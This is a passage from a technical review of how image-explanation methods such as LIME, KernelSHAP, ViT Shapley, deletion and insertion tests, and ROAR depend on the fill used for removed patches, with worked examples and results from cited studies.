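| None | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 point for each missing patch | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 points when A and C are both missing | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

In the last row the irrelevant patch C outranks B, which on its own is enough to identify the class.

Shapley values add up to the full-image score minus the score with everything removed, so the errors in the attributions add up to the error on the empty image, with the sign reversed. For example, if half the scans in a dataset show a tumour, an ideal model would return a tumour probability of 0.50 for an empty scan. For a scan scored at 0.95, the attributions would then add up to 0.45. If the model instead returns 0.05 for an all-black scan, they add up to 0.90, and half of that total comes from the fill. The brain-scan model of Sridhar and colleagues had a bias in this direction, and correcting its outputs for partial images improved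 both its LIME explanations and its SHAP explanations, which are estimates of Shapley values. Individual attributions can still be wrong when the output for the empty image is correct, because positive and negative errors can cancel in the sum.

Some errors cancel out in each patch's Shapley value. Suppose every border between a black patch and a visible one lowers the score by c points. The full image and the all-black image have no such borders, and the two patches on either side of a border affect the penalty in the same way, so the penalty doesn't change either patch's Shapley value.

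The same penalty does affect other methods. Occluding a patch in the middle of the image creates four borders and adds 4c to its attribution, while occluding a corner patch creates two borders and adds 2c. In LIME, the penalty cancels on average if each patch stays visible with probability 0.5. If that probability is 0.7 and the patches form a grid, the penalty adds 0.4c per border, or 1.6c in the middle and 0.8c in a corner. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so this error would make an explanation look more sensible than it is.

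*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single set, the one in which all other patches are visible. It calls the estimate unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. But the patches' effects on the score would also have to be additive. In the three-patch example, occlusion gives A, B and C zero each, however the patches vary across photos, because either A or B is sufficient without the other.

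### Which partial images each method relies on

A stand-in's error normally grows as more patches go missing, so how much it can distort an explanation depends on how many patches the method leaves visible. If LIME keeps each patch with probability 0.5, nearly all its partial images show roughly half of the 196 patches. With a probability of 0.7, nearly all show about 118 to 156. The Shapley formula instead gives equal total weight to every size of S, from 0 to 195 patches, so half of that weight goes to comparisons with at least half the image missing.

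KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, fits a linear model much as LIME does. It chooses the patterns and constrains the sum of the weights so that, with enough patterns, the solution is the Shapley value. The chance of drawing a pattern with k visible patches is proportional to

1/(k(N − k)).

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues explain that KernelSHAP's formula favours very small and very large sets of patches, where the effect of a single patch is easiest to see. For 196 patches, the formula implies that about 31 percent of the patterns leave fewer than 20 patches visible. Attention masking without fine-tuning does worst on images with so few visible patches, so KernelSHAP depends more than LIME does on a model that can handle them.

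### Training a model to output Shapley values

KernelSHAP is also slow. Covert and colleagues found that it needs more than 100,000 model evaluations per image to converge for a vision transformer. Their alternative, ViT Shapley, trains a second transformer to output the Shapley values of all patches in a single run.

The surrogate is a copy of the classifier, fine-tuned on partial images with attention masking to match the original model's output on the full image. The explainer starts as a copy of this surrogate, with the classification head replaced by one more attention layer and three fully connected layers, which give each patch one value per class.

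The training needs no known Shapley values. For each image, the researchers draw 32 sets of visible patches with the same probabilities as KernelSHAP and record the surrogate's score for each set. They then adjust the explainer to reduce the average of

(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ)²,

where v(∅) is the score with no patches visible and the sum runs over the patches in S. Before computing this loss, they shift all 196 values by the same amount so that they add up to the full-image score minus v(∅). The exact Shapley values give the lowest possible loss. Covert and colleagues prove that the explainer's average distance from them is at most

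√(2H(L − L\*)),

where L is the explainer's loss, L\* is the lowest possible loss, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.85. Since nobody knows L\* in advance, the bound justifies the training method but doesn't reveal how accurate a given explainer is.

To check accuracy, the group ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 ImageNette photos, which took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per photo. The explainer's values for the true class correlated with the converged values at nearly 0.8. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to get equally close, and a version that pairs each pattern with its opposite needed about 40,000. The explainer took about 19 hours to train on ImageNette and 60 on MURA, but then explained an image in about 10 milliseconds.

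Many studies use far fewer evaluations. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) treats KernelSHAP with 500 perturbations per image as ground truth for ViT-B/32. This model needs fewer evaluations because its patches are larger, giving 49 at the usual image size instead of 196. But 500 is still only about 10 evaluations per patch, compared with about 600 per patch in the 120,000 that Covert and colleagues needed. Attributions from so few evaluations may contain much sampling noise as well as any error from the stand-in.

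Covert and colleagues then ran deletion tests on 1,000 images per dataset. Each score is the area under the deletion curve for the true class, so lower is better. The table includes three of the other methods they tested. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the class score back through the layers, and RISE rates each patch by averaging the class score over random partial images that show it.

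| Ranking | ImageNette | MURA |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 |
| LRP | 0.779 | 0.551 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 |
| Occlusion | 0.917 | 0.694 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.847 |

ViT Shapley did best on both datasets. Random removal hardly lowers the probability on ImageNette, because a few patches are usually enough to tell ten very different classes apart. ViT Shapley's lead over random removal is larger on MURA, where the test used X-rays the model had labelled abnormal, and signs of abnormality often occupy a small area. Converged KernelSHAP values scored 0.589 on the 100 ImageNette photos, so a more accurate explainer could probably do better still.

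### What the fine-tuned classifier contributes

In these results, the surrogate supplies the scores that define the Shapley values, serves as the starting point for the explainer, and makes the predictions in the deletion test. ViT Shapley therefore explains the surrogate. Its attributions apply to the original classifier only if the surrogate's predictions are close to the original's best-effort predictions, and the deletion test doesn't measure how close they are.

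The random ranking was tested on the same surrogate, so an unequal test doesn't explain the lead over it. Covert and colleagues computed the RISE and occlusion explanations with zeroed pixels but tested them with masked attention on the surrogate. Some of the lead over these two methods may reflect that mismatch rather than a weakness of the methods.

Another experiment in the same paper used a classifier trained on partial images from the start, which therefore needed no surrogate. ViT Shapley then scored 0.736 on ImageNette, RISE 0.793 and the random ranking 0.957. ViT Shapley's lead over random shrank only slightly, from 0.260 to 0.221, but its lead over RISE fell from 0.169 to 0.057. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but it suggests that much of the original lead over RISE came from how the models handled missing patches.

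Overlooking the surrogate's role can also make ViT Shapley look worse than it is. *What Helps—and What Hurts* scores explanations by the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. It excludes ViT Shapley from its comparison because the method "achieves only 0.294" on ImageNette. Removing the least important patches first produces the same partial images as inserting the most important first, so the two areas are equal. The 0.294 probably comes from the results of Covert and colleagues, where ViT Shapley's insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.985 − 0.691 = 0.294.

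That would make it a result for the surrogate on ImageNette, while the scores in *What Helps—and What Hurts* were measured on other datasets with patches set to zero. LRP's score varies a lot with the set-up. It is 0.340 on ImageNet in that paper, but the same subtraction gives only 0.967 − 0.779 = 0.188 in the results of Covert and colleagues. ViT Shapley scores well above LRP in the one set-up that includes both methods.

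### Newer transformers and vision-language models

A model that tolerates missing patches can be harder to explain. *ShapBPT* (2026) compared several methods on a Swin transformer and found that all except its own gave considerable importance to the background. The paper attributes this to the transformer's robustness to masking and recommends replacing the removed content more carefully. This is plausible because, if removing the object barely lowers the score, even a small error introduced by the replacement can be larger than the object's true effect. But the comparison measures how well the explanations focus on the object, so it can't rule out that Swin does use the background.

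Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues changed the stand-in while keeping the model and the explanation method the same. They ran KernelSHAP on 100 yes-or-no questions about images, using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B. They then computed one score per answer from the attributions. The score is positive when the words of the question pull the answer towards the model's output without the image, and strongly negative when the image pulls the answer away from that output.

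| Stand-in | Average, all answers | Average, wrong answers | Rank correlation with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | −0.330 | +0.181 | – |
| Padding embedding | −0.439 | +0.034 | 0.986 |
| Average embedding | −0.608 | −0.154 | 0.947 |
| Tokens from a black image | −0.570 | −0.148 | 0.986 |
| Tokens from a grey image | −0.426 | −0.030 | 0.971 |
| Tokens from a blurred image | −0.363 | +0.138 | 0.982 |

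The stand-in hardly affects how the answers rank, but it changes the size of the scores and, for wrong answers, their sign. One would conclude from attention masking that the model relies on the question's wording when it is wrong, and conclude the opposite from black, grey or average tokens. The averages for wrong answers come from only part of a sample of 100, so their exact values are uncertain. The high correlations are across whole answers, so they don't show that the stand-ins agree on which patches matter within an image, where ResNet-50's explanations disagreed so badly.

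Differences between stand-ins also make it hard to compare results across papers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) name inconsistent fills as one reason studies of explanation methods reach conflicting conclusions. They tested 13 methods, including three that remove parts of the image (LIME, RISE and occlusion), on eight convolutional and transformer models under fixed settings. They found that method rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. Some of the change in ranking for the three removal methods may come from the fill, because even the same fill can cause different errors in different models, as black patches do in ResNet-50 and ViT-S.

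## Does the stand-in decide which explanation wins a deletion test?

Researchers often use a deletion test to choose between explanation methods. Like LIME and most Shapley methods, the test runs the classifier on partial images, so the stand-in can favour one method over another even if neither used a stand-in to compute its attributions. Changing the stand-in changes which method wins in some experiments but hardly matters in others.

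### How the test turns an order into a score

An attribution ranks the N patches from most to least relevant. For each k from 1 to N, the deletion test removes the k top-ranked patches, while the insertion test shows only those k and removes the rest. The two scores average the class score f over all the steps:

D = (1/N) Σ f(image without the top k patches)

I = (1/N) Σ f(image with only the top k patches).

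A good attribution should have a low D and a high I. I is also the area under the curve when the least relevant patches are removed first. Many studies combine the scores from the two orders into one number, I − D.

The deletion test grew out of pixel flipping, which replaces single pixels from most to least relevant and tracks the model's output. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) traces the approach to both pixel flipping and region perturbation, which replaces small regions. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced their deletion and insertion scores in 2018. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) still defines the area under the pixel-flipping curve in much the same way, and doesn't specify the "placeholder value" that replaces the removed pixels.

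A model's output can fall quickly even when the removed pixels didn't hold the evidence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares three explanation methods on two convolutional networks, filling the gaps by simple inpainting. One of the methods, Integrated Gradients, averages the model's gradient along a path from a blank image to the photo. Removing pixels in the order it ranked them made the output fall fastest at first, but then the fall stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that mislead a classifier. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masking to a comparison of attribution methods under zero and noise fills. It concludes that isolated pixels make the input unfamiliar, which lowers the score in addition to the effect of lost information.

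### A linear model with two different winners

Suppose each of three patches enters a model as a single number and the output is 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃. For the image (1, 3, 2), the output is 3. Filling patch i with the value b lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − b),

where wᵢ is the patch's weight. The table shows the effect of removing each patch under two fills, and the deletion scores of two orders.

| Fill | Effects of removing patches 1, 2 and 3 | Best order | D for order 2, 1, 3 | D for order 2, 3, 1 |
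|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, −2 | 2, 1, 3 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −2, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

With a fill of 0, removing patch 1 lowers the output by 2. With a fill of 2, removing it raises the output by 2, because the fill is larger than the patch's own value and the weight is positive. The patch therefore moves from second place to last, although the model and the image haven't changed. With a fill of −10, removing patch 1 lowers the output by 22, removing patch 2 lowers it by 13, and removing patch 3 raises it by 12, so the best order is 1, 2, 3.

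The same rule holds for any number of patches. The patch removed i-th stays missing for N − i + 1 of the N steps, so its effect counts that many times. D is lowest when the patches with the largest effects are removed first. Methods that rank patches by wᵢxᵢ therefore score best when the fill is 0, and methods that rank them by wᵢ(xᵢ − b) score best when the fill is another value b.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, used this kind of model to work out which methods each fill favours. In a linear model, saliency (the gradient of the output) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) both give each input its weight wᵢ. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives wᵢxᵢ, and Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE produce the same ranking when they also use a blank of zero. Picard and colleagues proved that these four methods get the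 best possible deletion score under a zero fill, and also the best insertion score.

They also analysed a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed input, and concluded that saliency and SmoothGrad win under it. Their proof has the order backwards. On average, the noise raises an input by 0.5 and therefore the output by wᵢ/2. In the example, removing patches 1, 2 and 3 changes the output by +1, +0.5 and −0.5. Keeping the deletion score low therefore requires removing patch 3 first and patch 1 last, the opposite of saliency's order. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order under noise differs from the best order under zeros.

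A vision transformer isn't linear, but a fill can distort the test's results in the same way. Blacking out the owner's black sleeve barely changes the image, so a ranking that puts the sleeve first scores poorly under a black fill, even if the classifier relies on the sleeve. The same ranking could score well under a white fill.

### Eleven fills on real classifiers

Picard and colleagues then ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photos. They used eleven fills:

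- single colours, such as zero, the dataset's mean or median, and a random colour
- uniform or Gaussian noise
- the mean colour of the photo itself, or its own pixels in shuffled order
- versions of the photo with scrambled frequencies, which keep some of its overall statistics.

The ranking of methods under deletion changed a lot with the fill, so a researcher could pick a fill that makes a preferred method look good. The group repeated the test on a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, using nine fills and 6,000 explanations, and found deletion just as unreliable.

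Insertion gave a more stable ranking on ResNet-50, but the group doesn't conclude that insertion is the better test. For each partial image, they measured how far its features inside the model were from those of the nearest training image. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill, so it favours whichever method brings the model back to familiar input in the fewest steps. That alone can make methods rank the same way under every fill. On the vision transformer, the insertion ranking depended more on the fill than on ResNet-50.

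The group also tested a ResNet-50 on images made entirely of fill. For most of the eight fills, the model predicted some class with high confidence, although its output for an empty image should not strongly favor any class. The fills that removed the most information, measured by the drop in the model's raw scores, also moved the images furthest from the training data. None of the existing fills did well at both removing information and keeping images close to the training data.

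Picard and colleagues argue that generated infill doesn't solve the problem, because it can restore the evidence that the test is meant to remove. They use a well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow first, and the deletion test removes it, but the generator adds new snow because the rest of the image shows a dog outdoors in winter. The score stays high, so the correct explanation looks wrong. In another of their examples, two very different masks led the generator to produce nearly the same picture, and so nearly the same deletion score.

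To address this, they make a separate fill for each model. They start from an image with the average frequency content of the dataset and adjust it until the features entering the model's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The last layer's output then depends almost entirely on its learned constants, so the image should carry no information about the class. The resulting images look very different from model to model, which supports the group's view that no single fill can be neutral for all of them.

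This fill balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better. That is partly by construction, since an image with features near zero can't be much further from the training set than the smallest training-image features are from zero. The fill's features are also near zero only when it covers the whole image. Halfway through a deletion test, patches of it sit next to patches of a photo, a combination that wasn't in the model's training data. The group didn't test the fill on cases where the correct ranking was known, so the better balance isn't yet evidence of more accurate rankings.

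### A transformer whose ranking barely changes

Some recent results on transformers are much more stable. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested nine attribution methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos with three fills: black, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the photo. The table shows I − D for five of the methods, for the predicted class of a ViT-B/16. The group's own method, AHA, appears twice, with and without a few extra optimisation steps for each photo.

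| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA with extra steps | 0.493 | 0.518 | 0.571 |
| TIS | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.516 |
| AHA | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.504 |
| MDA | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.464 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.387 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.227 |

The ten methods with full results rank in exactly the same order under all three fills. TIS, which computes its attributions by dropping sets of tokens, stays second although the test never drops a token. A method can therefore do well even if its own stand-in differs from the test's.

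These results don't contradict those of Picard and colleagues, because the conditions were easier. All three fills are fairly mild, with no noise or scrambled frequencies, and averaging over 50,000 photos means chance has little effect. Many of the gaps between methods are also large. Grad-CAM, which weights a model's last feature maps by their gradients, scores less than half as high as TIS, and no fill is likely to reverse a difference of that size.

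Where the gaps between explanations are small, the fill can change their ranking. On ViT-B/32, which has 32-pixel patches, AHA without the extra steps scores 0.375 with a black fill, behind TIS at 0.419 and MDA at 0.390. With a blurred fill it scores 0.465, ahead of TIS at 0.462 and MDA at 0.409. Switching from black to blur therefore reverses the order of AHA and MDA on this model. Schinagl and colleagues avoid choosing one fill by reporting the average over the three, but the average still depends on which fills are included.

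### Methods that search for the best order

AHA and MDA both optimise the test scores themselves. The earlier paper *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends such optimisation as a reference point, comparing every attribution with a random order and with the best order that a brute-force search can find. Wang and Wang studied how to search for optimal deletion orders in a paper at the ICML machine learning conference in 2024.

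There are too many orders of 196 patches to test them all. A greedy search, which tests every remaining patch at each step and removes the one that lowers the score most, needs 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs of the model for one photo. It can also miss the best order. In the earlier example, where either patch A or patch B is enough for the full score, removing any single patch changes nothing, so the search could start with the irrelevant patch C, although the best deletion order removes A and B first.

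MDA runs a search for each image, over both the order of the patches and the size of their attributions, and takes 13.6 seconds per photo on ViT-B/16. AHA instead trains a second network to produce a good ranking in a single run, in about 0.016 seconds. The obstacle is that sorting has no useful gradient. If a patch's attribution changes slightly, the order normally stays the same, and when the order does change, it jumps. Schinagl and colleagues get around this with a soft version of sorting:

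1. The network gives every pixel a value, and the training procedure averages these values over the cells of a grid.
2. It compares each cell's value aᵢ with evenly spaced target values pⱼ, one for each rank, using the similarity −(aᵢ − pⱼ)².
3. It adds random noise and rescales the resulting table of similarities until every row and column adds up to one. Each entry then states how strongly a cell belongs to a rank.
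4. Adding up the first k ranks gives a soft mask, in which a cell can be partly removed.
5. The procedure blends the photo with a fill according to the mask, runs the classifier, and adjusts the network to lower D and raise I.

Training uses 16 values of k per photo instead of all of them and takes about four and a half hours on four GPUs. Each classifier needs its own training run.

A method trained on the test's own score learns to exploit whatever lowers that score, including faults in how the model handles the fill. Schinagl and colleagues note that optimising single pixels could exploit artifacts specific to the model, so they rank larger cells, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks. The extra steps for each photo improve the scores further, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the explanation has also improved.

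Transferring an order to a different model gives some indication of how much it depends on the original model's peculiarities. Orders that MDA optimised for ViT-B/32 scored 24 percent lower on ViT-B/16 than orders optimised for ViT-B/16. For AHA without extra steps, the loss was only about 9 percent. Much of what AHA learns must therefore concern the photo or features both models share, while MDA's orders seem to depend more on one model's peculiarities. Some loss is legitimate, because two models can use different evidence, and the difference in patch size also puts the transferred orders at a disadvantage.

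In another check, the researchers made a ViT-B/16 rely on a known feature by fine-tuning it with a small white circle in every training photo of sunglasses. AHA had trained on the original model and at first highlighted the usual features. After several optimisation steps on the altered model, its map shifted to the circle. Optimising the test score can thus reveal the true cause, at least when the cause is small and decisive, but the researchers showed this only in example images and did not report a success rate.

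Changing the test conditions can also change how these methods rank. On the 50,000 photos with three fills, TIS has a higher average I − D than MDA, 0.496 against 0.456. Under MDA's own procedure, MDA scores higher, 0.624 against 0.565. That procedure uses black for deletion, a blur adapted to each photo for insertion, and 5,000 photos that the model classifies with high confidence. MDA's lead comes entirely from insertion, where it scores 0.856 against 0.761, while TIS still does better on deletion. TIS did better with an ordinary blur on the full set of photos, so the reversal must come from the adapted blur, the selection of photos or both.

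### Dropped tokens and blanked pixels in one test

Few studies run the same test with both pixels and tokens. Tomczyk and colleagues did, using their classifier that processes each part of a bird separately. They compared the contribution the explanation assigns to each part with the measured effect of removing that part. They also measured how much better the explanation's order did than a random order on deletion and insertion. The table gives their results for 200 test photos with a Base-size transformer and the much larger ViT-g.

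| Measure | ViT-B, tokens dropped | ViT-B, pixels blanked | ViT-g, tokens dropped | ViT-g, pixels blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, claimed and measured effects | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Gain over random order, deletion (%) | 15.3 | 8.3 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Gain over random order, insertion (%) | 17.1 | 8.5 | 16.7 | 9.5 |

Blanking pixels instead of dropping tokens cuts the gains nearly in half, even with the same model and explanations. The group attributes this to the replacement pixels, which still become tokens for the removed part and keep some of its evidence. With a mean-colour fill, 9.6 percent of the evidence remains in ViT-B and 5.9 percent in ViT-g, which is consistent with the larger drop in correlation for ViT-B.

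The stand-in changed the size of the result much more than the conclusion. Even with blanked pixels, the ViT-g version reached a correlation of 0.90, while a version in which all the parts exchange information reached 0.31. However, the comparison of stand-ins favors dropping tokens, because this classifier trained on parts in isolation, so its training included missing tokens but not blank patches. An ordinary vision transformer has trained on neither, so dropping tokens may not have the same advantage there.

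The correlation also depends on how much of the system the researchers rerun after blanking a part. The classifier first crops the photo to the bird and divides the bird into parts, and the tests above keep the original crop and parts. When the researchers repeated these steps too, the correlation for ViT-g fell from 0.93 to 0.62, and the crop moved in 42 percent of cases. The lower figure therefore reflects the effect of moving the crop as well as the effect of the missing part.

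### Do the two orders cancel the distortion?

In 2024, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed using both removal orders to address the dependence on the fill. According to Picard and colleagues, Blücher's team found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the fill, and introduced the symmetric relevance gain, I − D, to make the ranking more consistent. This measure made the ranking somewhat more stable across the fills they tested.

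At step k, insertion shows the top k patches and deletion hides them. Subtracting the deletion score D from the insertion score I removes any error that stays the same when the visible and hidden patches are swapped. Suppose every border between a filled patch and a visible one lowers the score by c points. Both partial images have their borders in the same places, so the penalty disappears from I − D. This helps because deletion alone would reward an attribution for scattering its top patches across the image, which creates more borders.

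An error that depends only on the number of missing patches also nearly cancels, because both tests use the same numbers, except that only insertion includes the full image and only deletion includes the empty one. This cancellation doesn't help rank methods on one model, because such an error adds the same amount to every method's score.

The fill effect in the linear model doesn't cancel at all. At each step, the deletion and insertion outputs add up to the output for the full image plus the output for the empty one, so

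I − D = f(full image) + f(empty image) − 2D.

The first two terms are the same for every order, so I − D always picks the same winner as D. In the three-patch example with a fill of 0, order 2, 1, 3 scores 4.33 and order 2, 3, 1 scores 1.67. With a fill of 2, they score 0.33 and 1.67, so the winner changes as it did before. Using both orders can't correct for a fill that changes which patches matter.

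Experiments disagree on whether I − D makes the ranking of methods less dependent on the fill. In the ViT-B/16 results of Schinagl and colleagues, changing the fill reverses the order of one pair of neighbouring methods under deletion alone and another pair under insertion alone. Neither pair changes order under I − D. But when Picard and colleagues computed I − D on a ResNet-50 with ten fills and twelve methods, the ranking still changed with the fill, about as much as under deletion or insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues found more stability because the fills in that earlier study removed less information.

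Combining the removal orders can also change which explanation method wins under a single fill. *What Helps—and What Hurts* sets patches to zero one at a time and tests BiCAM, a new method that combines attention with gradients and keeps negative attributions. Its closest competitor is AGCAM, an earlier method of the same type.

| ImageNet score | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first (lower is better) | 0.161 | 0.165 |
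| Least important first (higher is better) | 0.530 | 0.548 |
| Difference | 0.369 | 0.382 |

AGCAM does best when the most important patches are removed first, and BiCAM does best on the difference between removing the least important patches first and removing the most important first. BiCAM's advantage probably comes from its negative attributions, which rank patches that count against the class lowest, so removing the lowest-ranked patches first keeps the class score high. Someone who wants to know which patches supported the prediction might therefore prefer AGCAM.

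BiCAM's lead of 0.013 is statistically significant over five random seeds, but all five used the same fill. On ViT-B/16, switching from black to blur changed the gap between TIS and AHA by 0.016, so a different fill could plausibly erase a lead of this size. On VOC and COCO, two datasets of photos with several objects, BiCAM wins in both removal orders. Its lead in the difference is larger there, at 0.036 and 0.027, and comes almost entirely from removing the most important patches first.

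The same study shows that a higher removal score can conflict with other goals. On VOC, smoothing the attention weights more than in the standard setting raised BiCAM's removal score from 0.463 to 0.490, but BiCAM's overlap with the outlines of the queried objects fell from 0.37 to 0.21. The researchers kept the standard setting.

### Scores from different architectures

A deletion score depends on the model as well as the explanation. ResNet-50 loses nearly all its accuracy when black patches cover a random half of the image, so even a random ranking gives it a low deletion score. A vision transformer that keeps its prediction under the same masking gets a higher score with an equally good explanation, so comparing the two scores directly would make ResNet-50's explanation look better.

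Jia, Zhao and Li (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026) show how misleading such comparisons can be. They trained four models to recognise nine defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers. Each map is a 64-by-64 grid that marks every chip as normal or defective. They paired ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, and the other models with Grad-CAM. They also ran RISE on every model, since it needs only the model's outputs. All scores in the table are deletion scores, so lower is better.

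| Model | Usual method, zero fill | Usual method, blur fill | RISE, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With a zero fill, the explanations for the vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, look more than twice as good as those for the convolutional networks. With a blur, they are nearly the worst, and ResNet-18's are the best. Zero marks points with no wafer in these maps, so a zero fill erases a defect completely. A blur mixes each point with its neighbours and may leave enough of a compact defect for the model to recognise. Attention Rollout picks out small spots, and Jia and colleagues argue that this puts it at a disadvantage under blur. The table uses only one training run per model and 198 test maps, but the change for ViT-Tiny is far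 too large to be explained by the sample.

The differences almost vanish in the RISE column, where every model uses the same explanation method, so the transformer's lead under a zero fill came from the explanation methods and not from the models. Part of the lead may reflect resolution. ViT-Tiny divides a wafer map into 256 patches, whereas Swin-Tiny's last stage has only 2 by 2 positions, so Grad-CAM builds its map from just four values.

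RISE did not even out the scores on a second dataset, MVTec AD, where the task is to tell photos of defective products from photos of good ones. Its deletion scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, and it did worse than Grad-CAM on three of the four models. A score of 0.938 means that the probability of "defective" averaged 0.938 as the test removed the entire image. Such a model may well treat blank areas on a product as damage. In that case, the fill adds evidence for "defective" while the test is removing it, and the random masks that RISE uses to compute its maps would have the same problem.

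The deletion scores also didn't match how well the maps located the known defects. ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion score (0.770) of the four models with its usual method, but its maps overlapped most with the true defects. The model may have used other parts of the photo, or the fill may have distorted the score, and the scores can't show which.

Deletion scores can be compared more fairly between models by measuring where each falls between the scores of a random removal order and the best known order. Suppose the random and best known orders score 0.30 and 0.20 on a fragile model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on a robust one. An explanation that scores 0.25 on the fragile model and one that scores 0.60 on the robust model have each covered half the distance from random to best. The first would look better if we compared raw scores, and the second if we compared improvements over random (0.05 and 0.30).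 Both reference scores have to be measured with the same fill as the explanation's score, and a more thorough search might find a better order than the best one known.

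## Can the positions of the removed patches give the class away?

When the removal order depends on the image, the positions of the removed patches can be evidence about the class. For example, if a salience map outlines a bird and a test blacks out exactly the patches inside that outline, the bird's pixels are gone but the black region is still shaped like a bird. Patches removed at random give no such clue, because the same positions are equally likely to be chosen in any photo.

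In principle, the positions of two missing patches could identify the class of every ImageNet photo, if they followed a code that the classifier had learned. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common classes takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The position of one missing patch among 196 can carry up to 7.6 bits, and the positions of two can carry up to 14.2.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a code of this kind in L2X, an explanation method that trains two networks together, one to select which pixels to keep and the other to predict the class from them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, L2X kept one pixel out of 784 and still reached 96.0 percent accuracy. One pixel can't show a digit, so the selecting network must have recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues then trained a separate classifier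 on randomly masked digits, so it couldn't learn the code. Its accuracy on L2X's pixels was 11.4 percent, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

Most attribution methods have no second network to learn a code with. But a test that retrains the classifier on masked images supplies one.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed such a test, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

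1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour. The group used five levels, from 10 to 90 percent of the pixels.
3. At each level, train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, with their original labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

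Low accuracy counts in the attribution's favour, because the pixels it ranked highest seem to have held the evidence.

Retraining is meant to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photos, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unmodified photos fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A ResNet-50 trained on the modified photos reached 63.53 percent, so they still contained most of the evidence. Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

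Under ROAR, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. But ROAR trains a new classifier on the altered images and their correct labels. If the positions of the removed areas differ by class, the classifier can learn to predict the class from those positions.

### How a correct attribution can fail the test

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a simple example. The task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so the test removes them. The position of the hole then gives the retrained classifier the correct answer every time. Accuracy doesn't drop, so the correct attribution gets a poor score.

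They analyse this with mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits that knowing A provides about B, and I(A; B | D) is the same quantity when D is already known. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. With two equally common classes, for example, a value of half a bit means the best classifier's accuracy is between 75 and about 89 percent. The first term on the right is the class information in the visible pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last is the part of the mask's information that the altered image doesn't reveal, so it is subtracted.

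In the left-or-right example, suppose the background carries no information about the class:

| Fill | Visible pixels | Mask | Part of the mask's information that stays hidden | Total | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Impossible to detect | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

The mask is the same in both rows. What matters is whether the classifier can find the holes.

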